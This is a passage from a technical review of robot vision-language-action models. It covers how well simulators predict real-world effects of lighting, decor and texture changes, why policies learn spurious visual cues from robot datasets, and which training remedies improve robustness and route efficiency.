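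## Do results from simulators hold in real rooms?

Simulators are fairly good at predicting which robot-arm models will do best and which visual changes will do the most harm, but less reliable at predicting how far a model's success rate will fall. Researchers have hardly checked whether simulators can predict a loss of efficiency, because nearly all comparisons with physical robots record only success.

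### Two ways a simulator can mislead

Simulated surfaces and light may look so unlike real ones that they cause failures themselves. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear example from SIMPLER, its set of simulated copies of real robot test sites. Octo-Base, one of the models tested, picked up a Coke can in 29% of attempts on a physical robot, but in only 0.6% of attempts in simulated rooms with generic surfaces. New paint in those rooms would seem to have almost no effect on the model, because it already failed nearly every time.

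Simulator tests can also overstate how well an agent will perform in a real room. An agent trained in a simulator has learned how that program draws surfaces, edges and shadows. When a tester repaints the walls, the same program draws the new paint, so the agent may cope with it and still fail in a real room of the same colour. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* were trained and tested in the same simulator, so a high score under new lighting shows only that a model tolerates new simulated lighting.

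Li, Hsu and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons of navigation agents in real rooms and virtual copies. In one, researchers noted that agents trained in simulation may exploit the simulator's flaws. In the other, visual differences between the real and virtual rooms affected agents even when skilled artists had modelled the rooms.

### Why the order can be right and the losses wrong

To check a simulator, researchers make the same visual changes in simulation and around a physical robot. They then compare how much success the robot loses in each, and whether the changes (or the models) come out in the same order. These invented results show why both comparisons are necessary:

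| Change | Success lost in simulation | Success lost in the real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| New wall paint | 2 points | 5 points |
| New lamp | 5 points | 15 points |
| New worktop | 10 points | 40 points |

The simulator ranks all three changes correctly. The correlation is 0.995 because correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, whatever its slope. But a buyer who could accept a loss of 10 points would approve the new worktop based on the simulator's results, and the real robot would lose 40 points.

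Li, Hsu and colleagues measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each item, they take the largest real gap between it and any item the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. They then average these gaps over all items, so a perfect order scores zero. If the simulator had swapped the lamp and the worktop, the gap would be 0.25 for each and zero for the paint, giving an average of 0.17.

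A simulator may correctly rank models by their success in ordinary rooms and still be wrong about which model's performance would drop most if those rooms were repainted.

### How well did SIMPLER match real robots?

The models in SIMPLER were trained on data from real robots, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's graphics. Li, Hsu and colleagues compared six of them on one robot. On the physical robot, the full test for each model consisted of 75 attempts at picking up a can, 60 at moving one object near another, 54 at opening or closing drawers and 27 at putting an apple in a drawer.

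They tried two ways to handle the visual differences between simulated and real rooms. Visual matching puts a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copies real colours and textures onto the objects and the robot. The other method keeps the generic graphics but averages each model's success over rooms with different backgrounds, lighting, tabletops and clutter.

Visual matching predicted the models' real success better, with an average correlation of 0.92 against 0.78 and a rank violation of 0.06 against 0.14. The advantage in correlation came entirely from the drawer tasks, where the correlation was 0.94 against 0.49. The methods did about equally well on the other two tasks.

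Making only part of the scene realistic didn't always help. For three models on the drawer tasks, simulated and real success differed by an average of 27 points without visual matching and 20 with a photographic background. Adding realistic drawers increased the difference to 25, and making the robot realistic too reduced it to 14. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the scene reduce the models' performance.

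Visual matching is hard to use for invariance tests, however. The camera must stay still, which rules out navigation, and the light and shadows in the photograph are fixed, as they are in VLN-PE's scanned buildings. Li, Hsu and colleagues returned to the generic rooms to test visual changes. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore evidence only about ranking models in unchanged rooms.

That test used two versions of RT-1, an instruction-following model, one of them trained on randomly altered images. The real-robot results came from a 2023 study by Xie, Lee and colleagues, and the simulator imitated the changes made in that study. The table shows the average absolute change in success rate, in percentage points.

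| What changed | Ordinary copy: simulated | Ordinary copy: real | Copy trained on altered images: simulated | Copy trained on altered images: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Tabletop | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

For the ordinary copy, the simulator ranked all five changes correctly but greatly underestimated the effect of a new tabletop. For the other copy, it got the order slightly wrong but was never off by more than 5 points. In both simulation and reality, patterned tabletops did more harm than plain ones in a new colour.

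This table ignores the direction of an effect, which can hide a disagreement between simulated and real results. In simulation, the ordinary copy's success rose on both tasks, in both darker and brighter light. If its real success fell by the same amount, the table would show perfect agreement.

Tests in SIMPLER also led to a correct prediction about a change that nobody had yet tried on the real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colours of the robot's arm, and another model, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. When Li, Hsu and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

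### Do more realistic textures change the result?

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) found that realistic textures made little difference in its test, where a robot arm answers questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures, such as the one showing a sheep. Three VLA models answered four categories of question, first with the simulator's default textures and then with SIMPLER-style visual matching. No score changed by more than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 300 episodes per category.

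Five of the twelve comparisons are weak evidence, because with both sets of textures the model scored close to the 50% it would get by guessing. The other seven are better evidence. Magma, for instance, scored 79% on shapes with the default textures and 81% with the realistic ones. Lighting had larger effects in the same simulator. Dimming the lights by 30% lowered OpenVLA's score on shapes from 64% to 54%.

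The result doesn't contradict SIMPLER, where the benefit of visual matching varied from task to task. Kachaev and colleagues compared one simulated look with another and didn't repeat the check on a physical robot, so both versions could differ from reality in the same way.

### What did the original Colosseum compare?

*The Colosseum* trained two copies of PerAct, a model that turns camera and depth images into a coloured 3D grid and follows a written instruction. One copy learned four tasks from simulated demonstrations, and the other learned them from five real demonstrations per task. The researchers 3D-printed the real objects to match the shapes of the simulated ones. They tested each copy in the setting it was trained in, with three runs of ten episodes per condition.

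The overall R² (the share of variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) was 0.61. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for changes to the backdrop, the table's colour, the light's colour, and the colour or texture of the object that receives another, such as a peg. It was only about 0.5 for changes to the table's texture and the colour of the object being moved.

These figures probably overstate how well the simulator predicts the effect of redecoration. The researchers correlated success rates for individual tasks, not the drops in success when the scene changed. If one task is easy in both the simulator and the real room and another is hard in both, the correlation will be high even if the new table colour has no effect. Subtracting each task's success rate in the unchanged scene before correlating would remove this problem.

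Another limit of the design is that the simulated and real models were trained differently. It can therefore show whether the same kind of model has similar weaknesses in simulation and reality, but not whether a simulator predicts what a particular robot will do. On the real robot, a new colour on the object to be moved cut success by 83%. A later hardware check by Morgan and colleagues, using a single model that wasn't a VLA, gave an R² of 0.49, although the share of success the model retained differed between simulation and reality by only 12 points on average.

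### RoboLab: realistic scenes for models trained on real robots

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) is designed to provide realistic scenes without reconstructing real rooms from video, which can take about an hour per scene. It arranges around 300 ready-made objects in the Isaac simulator, with an office-like background, natural lighting and camera positions close to those in the models' training data. The models learned their robot skills only from real demonstrations, so they can't pass through familiarity with the simulator.

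RoboLab ranked four models in the same order as RoboArena, which compares models on physical robots. A random order would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. RoboArena gives models relative ratings, as in chess, so the comparison can't show whether simulated and real success rates agree. It also doesn't test whether visual changes have the same effect in simulation and on physical robots.

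RoboLab does report how long the arm took after visual changes, apparently counting only successful runs:

| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 97%, 14.5 s | 93%, 17.9 s | 7%, 31.1 s |
| Strong shadows | 100%, 16.0 s | 90%, 12.4 s | 0% |
| Dim light | 90%, 9.1 s | 70%, 13.1 s | 70%, 35.5 s |
| Too much light | 100%, 13.9 s | 100%, 9.6 s | 0% |
| Background | 85%, 14.4 s | 70%, 21.3 s | 25%, 31.6 s |
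| Table texture | 88%, 19.0 s | 60%, 19.0 s | 23%, 28.1 s |

Yang, Dagli and colleagues describe the models as robust to lighting, but that description fits only π0.5 well. The table has no row for the unchanged scene, so it can't show whether any of these changes slowed the arm down. Repeating the runs in the original scene would have given a simple test of efficiency. The times also combine two tasks, one of which involves moving an extra object.

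### Can edited pictures or generated video replace the real test?

Some researchers try to predict a robot's performance without building a simulated or real scene. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use an image editor to change features such as the lighting or background in photographs from the robot's cameras. They then measure how much the robot model's internal representation of each edited photograph differs from its representations of familiar ones.

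The method turns this into a predicted success rate by setting a threshold. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the researchers choose the threshold so that 35% of ordinary pictures count as unfamiliar. If 60% of the edited pictures exceed it, the method predicts 40% success. In more than 500 real trials under twelve changed conditions, the predictions were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for another. That is accurate enough to detect a serious weakness but not a small drop in success. Because the method uses only the start of an episode, it can't predict the robot's path.

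In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generate the whole episode as video. They edit the first image, and a video model fills in the views from the robot's other cameras. The robot's model then chooses movements, the video model predicts what would happen next, and people judge whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot, some of them in real copies of the edited scenes. For their best model, they correctly predicted that distracting objects would do the least harm, a coloured background cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the rank violation was 0.06. But predicted success was lower than real success, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos.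 The test didn't include lighting, and each episode lasted only eight seconds, which leaves little time for a detour.

### Which changes have physical robots faced?

Researchers have tested physical robot arms with new lighting, backdrops, table colours and patterns, and with new colours and textures on the objects and the arm. They usually tried only a few versions of each. *The Colosseum*, for example, used two alternatives for each type of change.

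None of the robot-arm studies reviewed here reports whether a change in materials, lighting or decor made a physical arm take a longer path. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores success and partial progress after changes to lighting and background, but neither score measures path length. For navigation, *NavTrust* counted steps in its one trial on a real robot, but it altered the camera images rather than the room.

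Measuring the hand's path would take little extra equipment, because a robot arm's controller can calculate the hand's position from the joint angles. Comparing simulated and real path lengths also requires a simulated arm that moves like the real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues found that a simulated arm with the real controller's settings strayed from the recorded path and missed the can, so they tuned its stiffness and damping until the two paths closely matched. Without that step, a difference in path length could come from the simulated joints rather than the decor.

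## Why do agents rely on irrelevant visual cues, and what reduces it?

Agents learn to rely on irrelevant visual cues when those cues appeared alongside particular tasks in their training data. If every demonstration of fetching an apple took place in a cream kitchen, the cream walls predict the task as well as the instruction does. Varying the decor independently of the task weakens this link, and several other remedies raise success in altered scenes. Almost nobody has measured whether these remedies shorten routes or plans.

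### Three explanations for a drop

A robot that reaches the fridge more slowly after its owners repaint may have learned a spurious cue, such as "the fridge is in the cream room". The paint may instead have removed information the robot needed, for example by making the fridge the same colour as the wall behind it. It's also possible that the fridge is as visible as before, but the robot's vision encoder can't handle the new images. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which the rest of the model uses to choose an action. If the encoder was never trained on glossy green walls, its numbers for "fridge, two metres ahead" may be too unusual for the rest of the model to use.

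To separate these explanations, a tester can swap colours the robot already knows, giving the kitchen the bedroom's paint and vice versa. The tester can also retrain the robot in the changed house, or train a probe, a simple program that predicts where the fridge is from the encoder's output.

| Cause | Familiar colours swapped between rooms | Robot retrained in the changed house | Probe trained on the original house, used in the changed one |
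|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Robot heads for the wrong room | Recovers | Still finds the fridge |
| Missing information | Little effect, if the swap hides nothing | Stays worse | Fails, even after retraining |
| Unfamiliar images | Little effect | Recovers | Fails, but works after retraining |

The swap gives the most direct evidence of a spurious cue because it introduces no new colours. For instance, agents that had learned that beds are in green rooms walked into a green living room and stopped there. The causes can also combine, in which case the results will be less clear-cut than those in the table.

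Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *RobustVLA* after watching a real robot arm fail. They attributed failures under added camera noise to the arm not identifying the object clearly, and failures under an added neon light to images unlike those in training. They inferred both causes from the failures themselves, without a probe or a swap.

Whether a longer search counts as inefficient depends on its cause. It is reasonable if the robot can no longer see the fridge from the door, but not if the robot visits the bedroom first because that room is now cream-colored.

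### How robot datasets tie the background to the task

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced reliance on spurious cues to the way researchers assemble large robot datasets. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes that many teams recorded separately, each with its own robots, rooms and tasks. In simulation, three models trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

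The researchers first measured how varied the images were within each of 27 sub-datasets. They converted the opening image of every episode into a list of numbers and calculated

S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖a − b‖²)]

where a and b are the numbers for two randomly chosen images, E is the average over such pairs, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, S is 1, and it rises as they spread out. Every robot sub-dataset scored far below the ordinary image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, whose creators had aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower.

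The sub-datasets' images also hardly overlapped. On a map that places similar images close together, each sub-dataset formed a separate cluster, whereas ordinary image collections were intermingled. The instructions didn't overlap much either, but they were closer together than the images. Xing and colleagues suggest that this makes a model more likely to rely on the visual cue, because neural networks tend to learn large, simple differences first.

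### How much does the background reveal?

Suppose lab A films only apple errands in a cream kitchen, and lab B films only table wiping in a green one. The walls then identify the task perfectly. Xing and colleagues measure such a link with normalised mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where u is what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v is what doesn't, such as the background. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and I is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the background reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each fully determines the other.

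For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or backgrounds in common, they prove that

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and backgrounds within each sub-dataset. The proof is short if tasks and backgrounds are independent within each lab. The walls reveal which lab made the recording, which is one bit, and they reveal nothing else about the task. So I is 1. The entropy of the tasks is one bit for the lab plus the average entropy within the two labs, and the same goes for the backgrounds. Together they come to 2 + C/2, and 2/(2 + C/2) equals 4/(C + 4).

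With one task and one background per lab, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common backgrounds per lab, C is 8 and Ī falls to 0.33, so variety within each lab makes the background a less complete cue to the task. But the background still gives one bit of information about the task, because a cream kitchen rules out all four of lab B's tasks.

Removing it takes overlap between the labs. For this case Xing and colleagues give an upper limit,

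Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

where K measures how much of each sub-dataset consists of tasks and backgrounds that also occur in the other. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, at which point the limit is zero.

This limit holds only if the labs also use the shared tasks and backgrounds in similar proportions. Suppose both labs film both tasks in both kitchens, but 90% of lab A's episodes are apple errands and 90% are in the cream kitchen, while lab B has the reverse. K is then 4, yet a robot that guessed "apple" whenever it saw cream walls would be right 82% of the time. Adding a few recordings of each task in the other lab's kitchen therefore won't remove the correlation between task and background.

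### The controlled experiments

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks to build training sets with a deliberate false link between camera viewpoint and object position. Half of the data paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, and the other half paired different viewpoints with different positions. They then tested each model on the opposite pairings, so a model that used the viewpoint to guess the task would reach for the wrong place.

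The experiments used three models: a small one without language, a VLA model with fewer than a billion parameters, and π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. All three failed every attempt when there was little variety within each half and a large gap between the halves. Widening the range of viewpoints or bringing the two ranges closer together led to some successes. The models stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so a model can improve while its success rate is still zero. More object positions also helped the two models that take instructions, but not the one without language.

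More visual variety can make agents rely more on irrelevant cues if the variation is correlated with the task. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the smaller VLA model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Repainting a training kitchen in ten colours would have the same flaw if each task had its own colour.

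The real-robot experiment used one arm and two cameras. π0 learned one task seen through camera A and another seen through camera B. When the researchers asked for the second task but showed the model camera A's view, it did the first. They then compared two fixes:

| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task, from 0 to 1 | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
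| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object appeared in both sets of recordings, linking them. When it made up half of each set, Ī fell only from 1 to 0.4, because each original task still appeared from only one camera. Even so, the model stopped using the camera view to choose the task. In a related experiment, the researchers used image editing to swap objects between scenes, which cut a real robot arm's tendency to do the wrong task from 0.8 to about 0.25.

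None of these experiments changed paint or lamps. Camera viewpoint is also a less clear example of an irrelevant feature, because the arm needs it to convert a position in the image into a movement. The mechanism should apply to wall colour too, and the wall-colour experiment in navigation supports that. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify which cues models trained on the full collection use. They also measured success rather than path length.

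### An older version of the problem in navigation

Agents that follow written directions also depended on the look of the buildings they trained in. Zhang and colleagues (2020) traced this environment bias to low-level visual appearance, partly by dividing the environments between training and testing in different ways. Features that described only the kinds of object in view narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new buildings on three datasets, which supports this explanation and suggests a way to reduce the bias. However, these features discard colour, so an agent that uses them can't follow "turn left at the red door".

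### Scenes that permit only one task

A model can also ignore its instruction because the scene makes the instruction unnecessary. *RoboFollow* measures how far the scene settles the task with scene entropy,

H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

where s is a starting scene, t is a task, and p gives their shares of the training demonstrations. If each scene has only one task, the result is 0 bits and the model never needs to read the instruction. LIBERO's main tasks score 0.88 bits. That is the score they would have if ten of the 40 tasks shared one scene, two shared another, and each of the remaining 28 had a scene to itself. *RoboFollow* has 75 tasks in only six scenes and scores 3.78 bits, which is as much uncertainty as a choice between about 14 equally likely tasks.

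The instruction matters far more in these crowded scenes than on LIBERO, where blank instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on some groups of tasks. In familiar scenes that tested spatial relations, π0.5 chose the right object and action 99% of the time with the normal instruction and 16% with a blank one.

π0 had apparently learned each instruction as a label for a fixed movement. It had distinguished between 16 instructions in the same scene, so it must have been using the words. But when testers kept the instructions the same and swapped the positions of the objects, π0's score for choosing correctly in the spatial-relations scene fell from 98.2% to 0.0%, and π0.5's fell from 99.1% to 45.5%.

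A stronger VLM didn't solve this. The VLM inside the fine-tuned π0.5 correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one scene, while Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19. But a robot model built around Qwen3-VL chose correctly only 6.3% of the time after the objects swapped places. Extra training on questions about pictures didn't help, and neither did two methods meant to give the instruction more influence over the robot's movement.

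Adding ordinary training data helped a little. Training with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised π0.5's score after the swap from 72.8% to 79.0% in a scene about colour, size and shape. The researchers didn't train on more varied object layouts, which would address the cause most directly.

This may be how some models tolerated new backgrounds in LIBERO, since a memorised movement is enough where a scene has only one task.

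### More varied training images

The simplest remedy is to train in scenes that look different from one another. *LIBERO-Plus* generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and other features, then trained an OpenVLA-OFT model further on them. The table gives the model's success rates on the benchmark before and after this training.

| What changed in the test | Before | After |
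|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| All seven kinds of change | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The gains for lighting and background were small because the model had few failures there to fix, though about 30% of them were removed in each case. The training and test scenes came from the same generator, so the results don't show how the model would perform under a kind of change that wasn't in its training. The model also got more training overall, and there was no second copy given the same amount of extra training on unvaried scenes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the variety.

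Random variation can also do harm, as a comparison by Guo and colleagues suggests. They trained one copy of π0 on randomly chosen alterations to its images and instructions:

| Test condition in LIBERO | π0 | Random alterations | Full RobustVLA method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Shifted image colours | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
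| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |

Training on randomly altered images more than doubled success with dead pixels but reduced it under new lighting. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model adapted too closely to a few easy kinds of alteration. In earlier work on navigation agents that don't use language, randomly altering colours helped mostly early in training, and frozen DINOv2 features were more useful.

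### Training for the same movement in both images

RobustVLA, the method in the last column, starts from the idea that a change in the image that leaves the task alone should leave the best movement alone too. During training, the model sees a demonstration's original images and an altered version of them, and must produce the demonstrator's movement from both. If L is the usual training error, the method minimises

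L(original input) + λ · L(altered input)

where λ sets how much the altered version counts. A selection rule favours the kinds of alteration that increase the error most, while still trying the others now and then. The method also trains the model to cope with small errors in its own movements.

It raised average success over 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 76.6%. The gain for new lighting was only 1.3 points, which could be chance. The gain was clearer, at 7.8 points, for shifted image colours, which alter the picture but not the room.

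Consistency between images doesn't explain these two gains by itself. When Guo and colleagues kept the altered images but left out the training on movement errors, success was 94.3% under new lighting, the same as for plain π0, and 58.7% with shifted colours, slightly worse than π0. Without the selection rule, success was 92.4% and 62.3%, respectively. Only the full combination did better than π0 on both. For dead pixels, the altered images alone were enough, with success reaching 90.8%.

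RobustVLA's advantage was larger on a real arm with 25 demonstrations per task. When the arm had to pick up a blue bowl despite disturbances to the scene, images, instructions or motors, RobustVLA succeeded 92.5% of the time and π0 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 95% and 65%. The scene disturbances were a neon light and irrelevant objects, and the overall figures don't show how much the light affected success.

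This remedy could plausibly improve efficiency, because it trains the model to make the same movement in both scenes. But Guo and colleagues report only success rates and computing time, not the length of the hand's path.

### Separating where from what

A different approach limits how the image can influence the movement. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built w²VLA ("where" and "what"), which splits a command into an object, such as "banana", and a skill, such as "rotate 90 degrees". A frozen VLM compares "banana" with each patch of the image and produces a map of where the banana probably is. The model applies this location first, then the skill. For instructions with several steps, a separate VLM planner breaks the request into such commands, but the robot's images still go directly to the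 model that controls the arm.

The model also receives general visual information, which can reintroduce spurious cues. The method therefore hides image patches at random during training, with a probability of one half, so that the model can't depend on an object's appearance to choose the skill.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm. Each model learned one skill with each of two objects, then was asked to swap the skills. Scores combined choosing the right object, using the right skill and finishing the task. w²VLA averaged 91.7%, π0.5 38.2% and a third model, OTTER, 30.6%. OTTER and π0.5 usually chose the right object but performed the skill paired with it in training, as they would if they were relying on a spurious cue. On one pair of objects, w²VLA scored 94.4% with the full design, 58.3% without the hidden patches and 55.6% with the skill applied before the location.

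Its results on *LIBERO-Plus* look impressive for cosmetic changes:

| Model | Original scenes | New lighting | New background | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| w²VLA | 88.6% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| OTTER | 77.2% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 49.1% |

w²VLA lost 1.6 points under new lighting and 1.1 with new backgrounds. But in this test it got the objects' locations from the simulator, because some of LIBERO's objects don't look like their names. (The "cream cheese" is a plain blue box.) New paint couldn't disturb a location that came from the simulator, so the test leaves out one of the main ways in which redecoration might cause trouble. π0.5 lost about as little as w²VLA without this help, although it is a far larger model and had trained on far more robot data.

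The camera result shows a weakness in w²VLA's design. The model learns which movement goes with each location in the image, and that link no longer holds when the camera moves. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest fixing this by converting the location into 3D coordinates. They too report success but not path length.

### Correcting the picture first

A tester can try to repair a model's input instead of retraining the model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues built StressDART to do this for the difficult pictures in *RoboStressBench*. A VLM first identifies the main problem, such as darkness or glare. An image editor then tries to fix it, for example by brightening the picture, and the VLM answers the question using both the original and edited pictures.

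With Qwen3-VL-4B as the VLM, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%. The edited picture alone gave 48.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the editing. The next larger model in the same family scored 49.7% on the unedited pictures. These are averages over the whole benchmark, which also includes unusual viewpoints and blocked objects.

This approach best suits the third explanation, in which the picture contains the information but in a form the model handles badly. If the picture is too dark to show the fridge, an editor can only guess and might add one that isn't there. The system answers questions about still pictures, so nobody knows whether it would shorten a plan. A household planner would also have to wait for the editor each time it looked around.

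### The one visual remedy with a measured gain in efficiency

*NavTrust* compared four remedies for agents that follow written routes. Three of them deal with damaged camera or depth images, and the researchers tried these on ETPNav:

- **Data augmentation** adds damaged images to the training data.
- **Teacher-student distillation** trains a second copy of the agent on damaged images to imitate the decisions and internal features of a copy that already copes with them.
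- **Adapters** are small added components that learn to correct the image or depth features while the rest of the network stays fixed.

The fourth remedy uses a language model to rewrite confusing or malicious instructions, so it doesn't help with decor. On a real robot, it cut Uni-NaVid's steps from 55 to 33 when the instruction had been reworded in a professional style.

| Remedy | Success retained with damaged colour images | Success retained with damaged depth images |
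|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new damage in every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, same damage for a whole episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with stronger damage | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Keeping the same damage for a whole episode probably worked better because ETPNav builds a map as it goes, and damage that changes from frame to frame makes the map unstable. Constant damage is also closer to redecoration, since a green wall stays green for the whole visit. The adapters did well with depth but badly with colour, which *NavTrust* attributes to a poor match with the colour-image network.

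These simulator results cover only success. The researchers also tried augmentation in their real-robot trial, where dark, grainy images had doubled ETPNav's steps to the goal from 25 to 50. The extra training reduced that to 42. When some frames went completely black, it reduced the steps from 52 to 46.

So the training removed 8 of the 25 extra steps in the first case and 6 of the 27 in the second. This is the only measured gain in efficiency among the remedies for altered images. It comes from a single task, so a difference of six or eight steps could be chance unless the robot's routes vary very little between runs. The result also applies to camera faults rather than to changes in paint or lamps.

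### When an agent ignores too much

All of these remedies teach a model to disregard something, and they can go too far. If training makes a robot's encoder produce the same numbers for a red cup as for a blue one, new paint on the walls won't affect the robot, but it can only guess when somebody asks for the red cup. The real arm that learned from strongly altered colours could no longer reliably tell a red ball from a blue one.

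RobustVLA's assumption fails in the same way if a colour shift is strong enough. If the shift turns a blue bowl green, the best movement stays the same only when no other bowl is on the table. To avoid teaching the wrong lesson, the alterations in training have to be small enough that the instruction still matches the image.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict in training on clean and damaged images together, because clean images reward a model for noticing fine detail and damaged ones reward it for ignoring detail. The method therefore trains the model first on disturbances of increasing severity, then on clean data to restore its precision. On OpenVLA, this raised success by up to 12.6% for disturbances like those in training and 7.8% for new ones. But these gains are on LIBERO, where the scene often reveals the task, so they don't show that the model can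 still tell colours apart when a task requires it.

An invariance test therefore needs companion tests in which the robot's behaviour should change. Suppose a red cup is on the left and a blue one is on the right. The table shows how four robots would respond to a request for the red cup, first in a repainted kitchen and then in two companion tests.

| Robot | Kitchen repainted | Request changed to the blue cup | Red cup requested after the cups swap places |
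|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the cups by colour | Left | Right | Right |
| Always reaches left | Left | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Has memorised "red" as left and "blue" as right | Left | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Can't tell the colours apart | Either side | Either side | Either side |

The first three robots all pass the invariance test. Changing the request exposes the robot that always reaches left, but only swapping the cups exposes the third robot, which has memorised the positions. π0 behaved like the third robot in *RoboFollow*, so a tester should change the words and the layout separately.

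*JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses a similar set-up with a real robot. Its 11 tabletop tasks share objects, containers and movements but require different outcomes, so the robot can't tell what to do from the image alone. It tests new scenes separately from new wordings of the same instructions. The new wordings are a second invariance test, because the robot should do the same thing as before. The choice between tasks in the same workspace is the companion test, because the robot should act differently when the task changes.

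A test of efficiency should be paired with a second test in which the best plan changes by a known amount. For a planner, a dirty mug that needs washing adds steps, as in *AsgardBench*. For a navigation agent, the tester can move the goal closer. Suppose a robot always tours the whole kitchen in the same order before stopping at the fridge. It takes 40 steps whether the walls are cream or green, so its efficiency appears unaffected by decor. If the tester then moves the fridge next to the starting point and the robot still takes 40 steps, the steady count came from a fixed routine.
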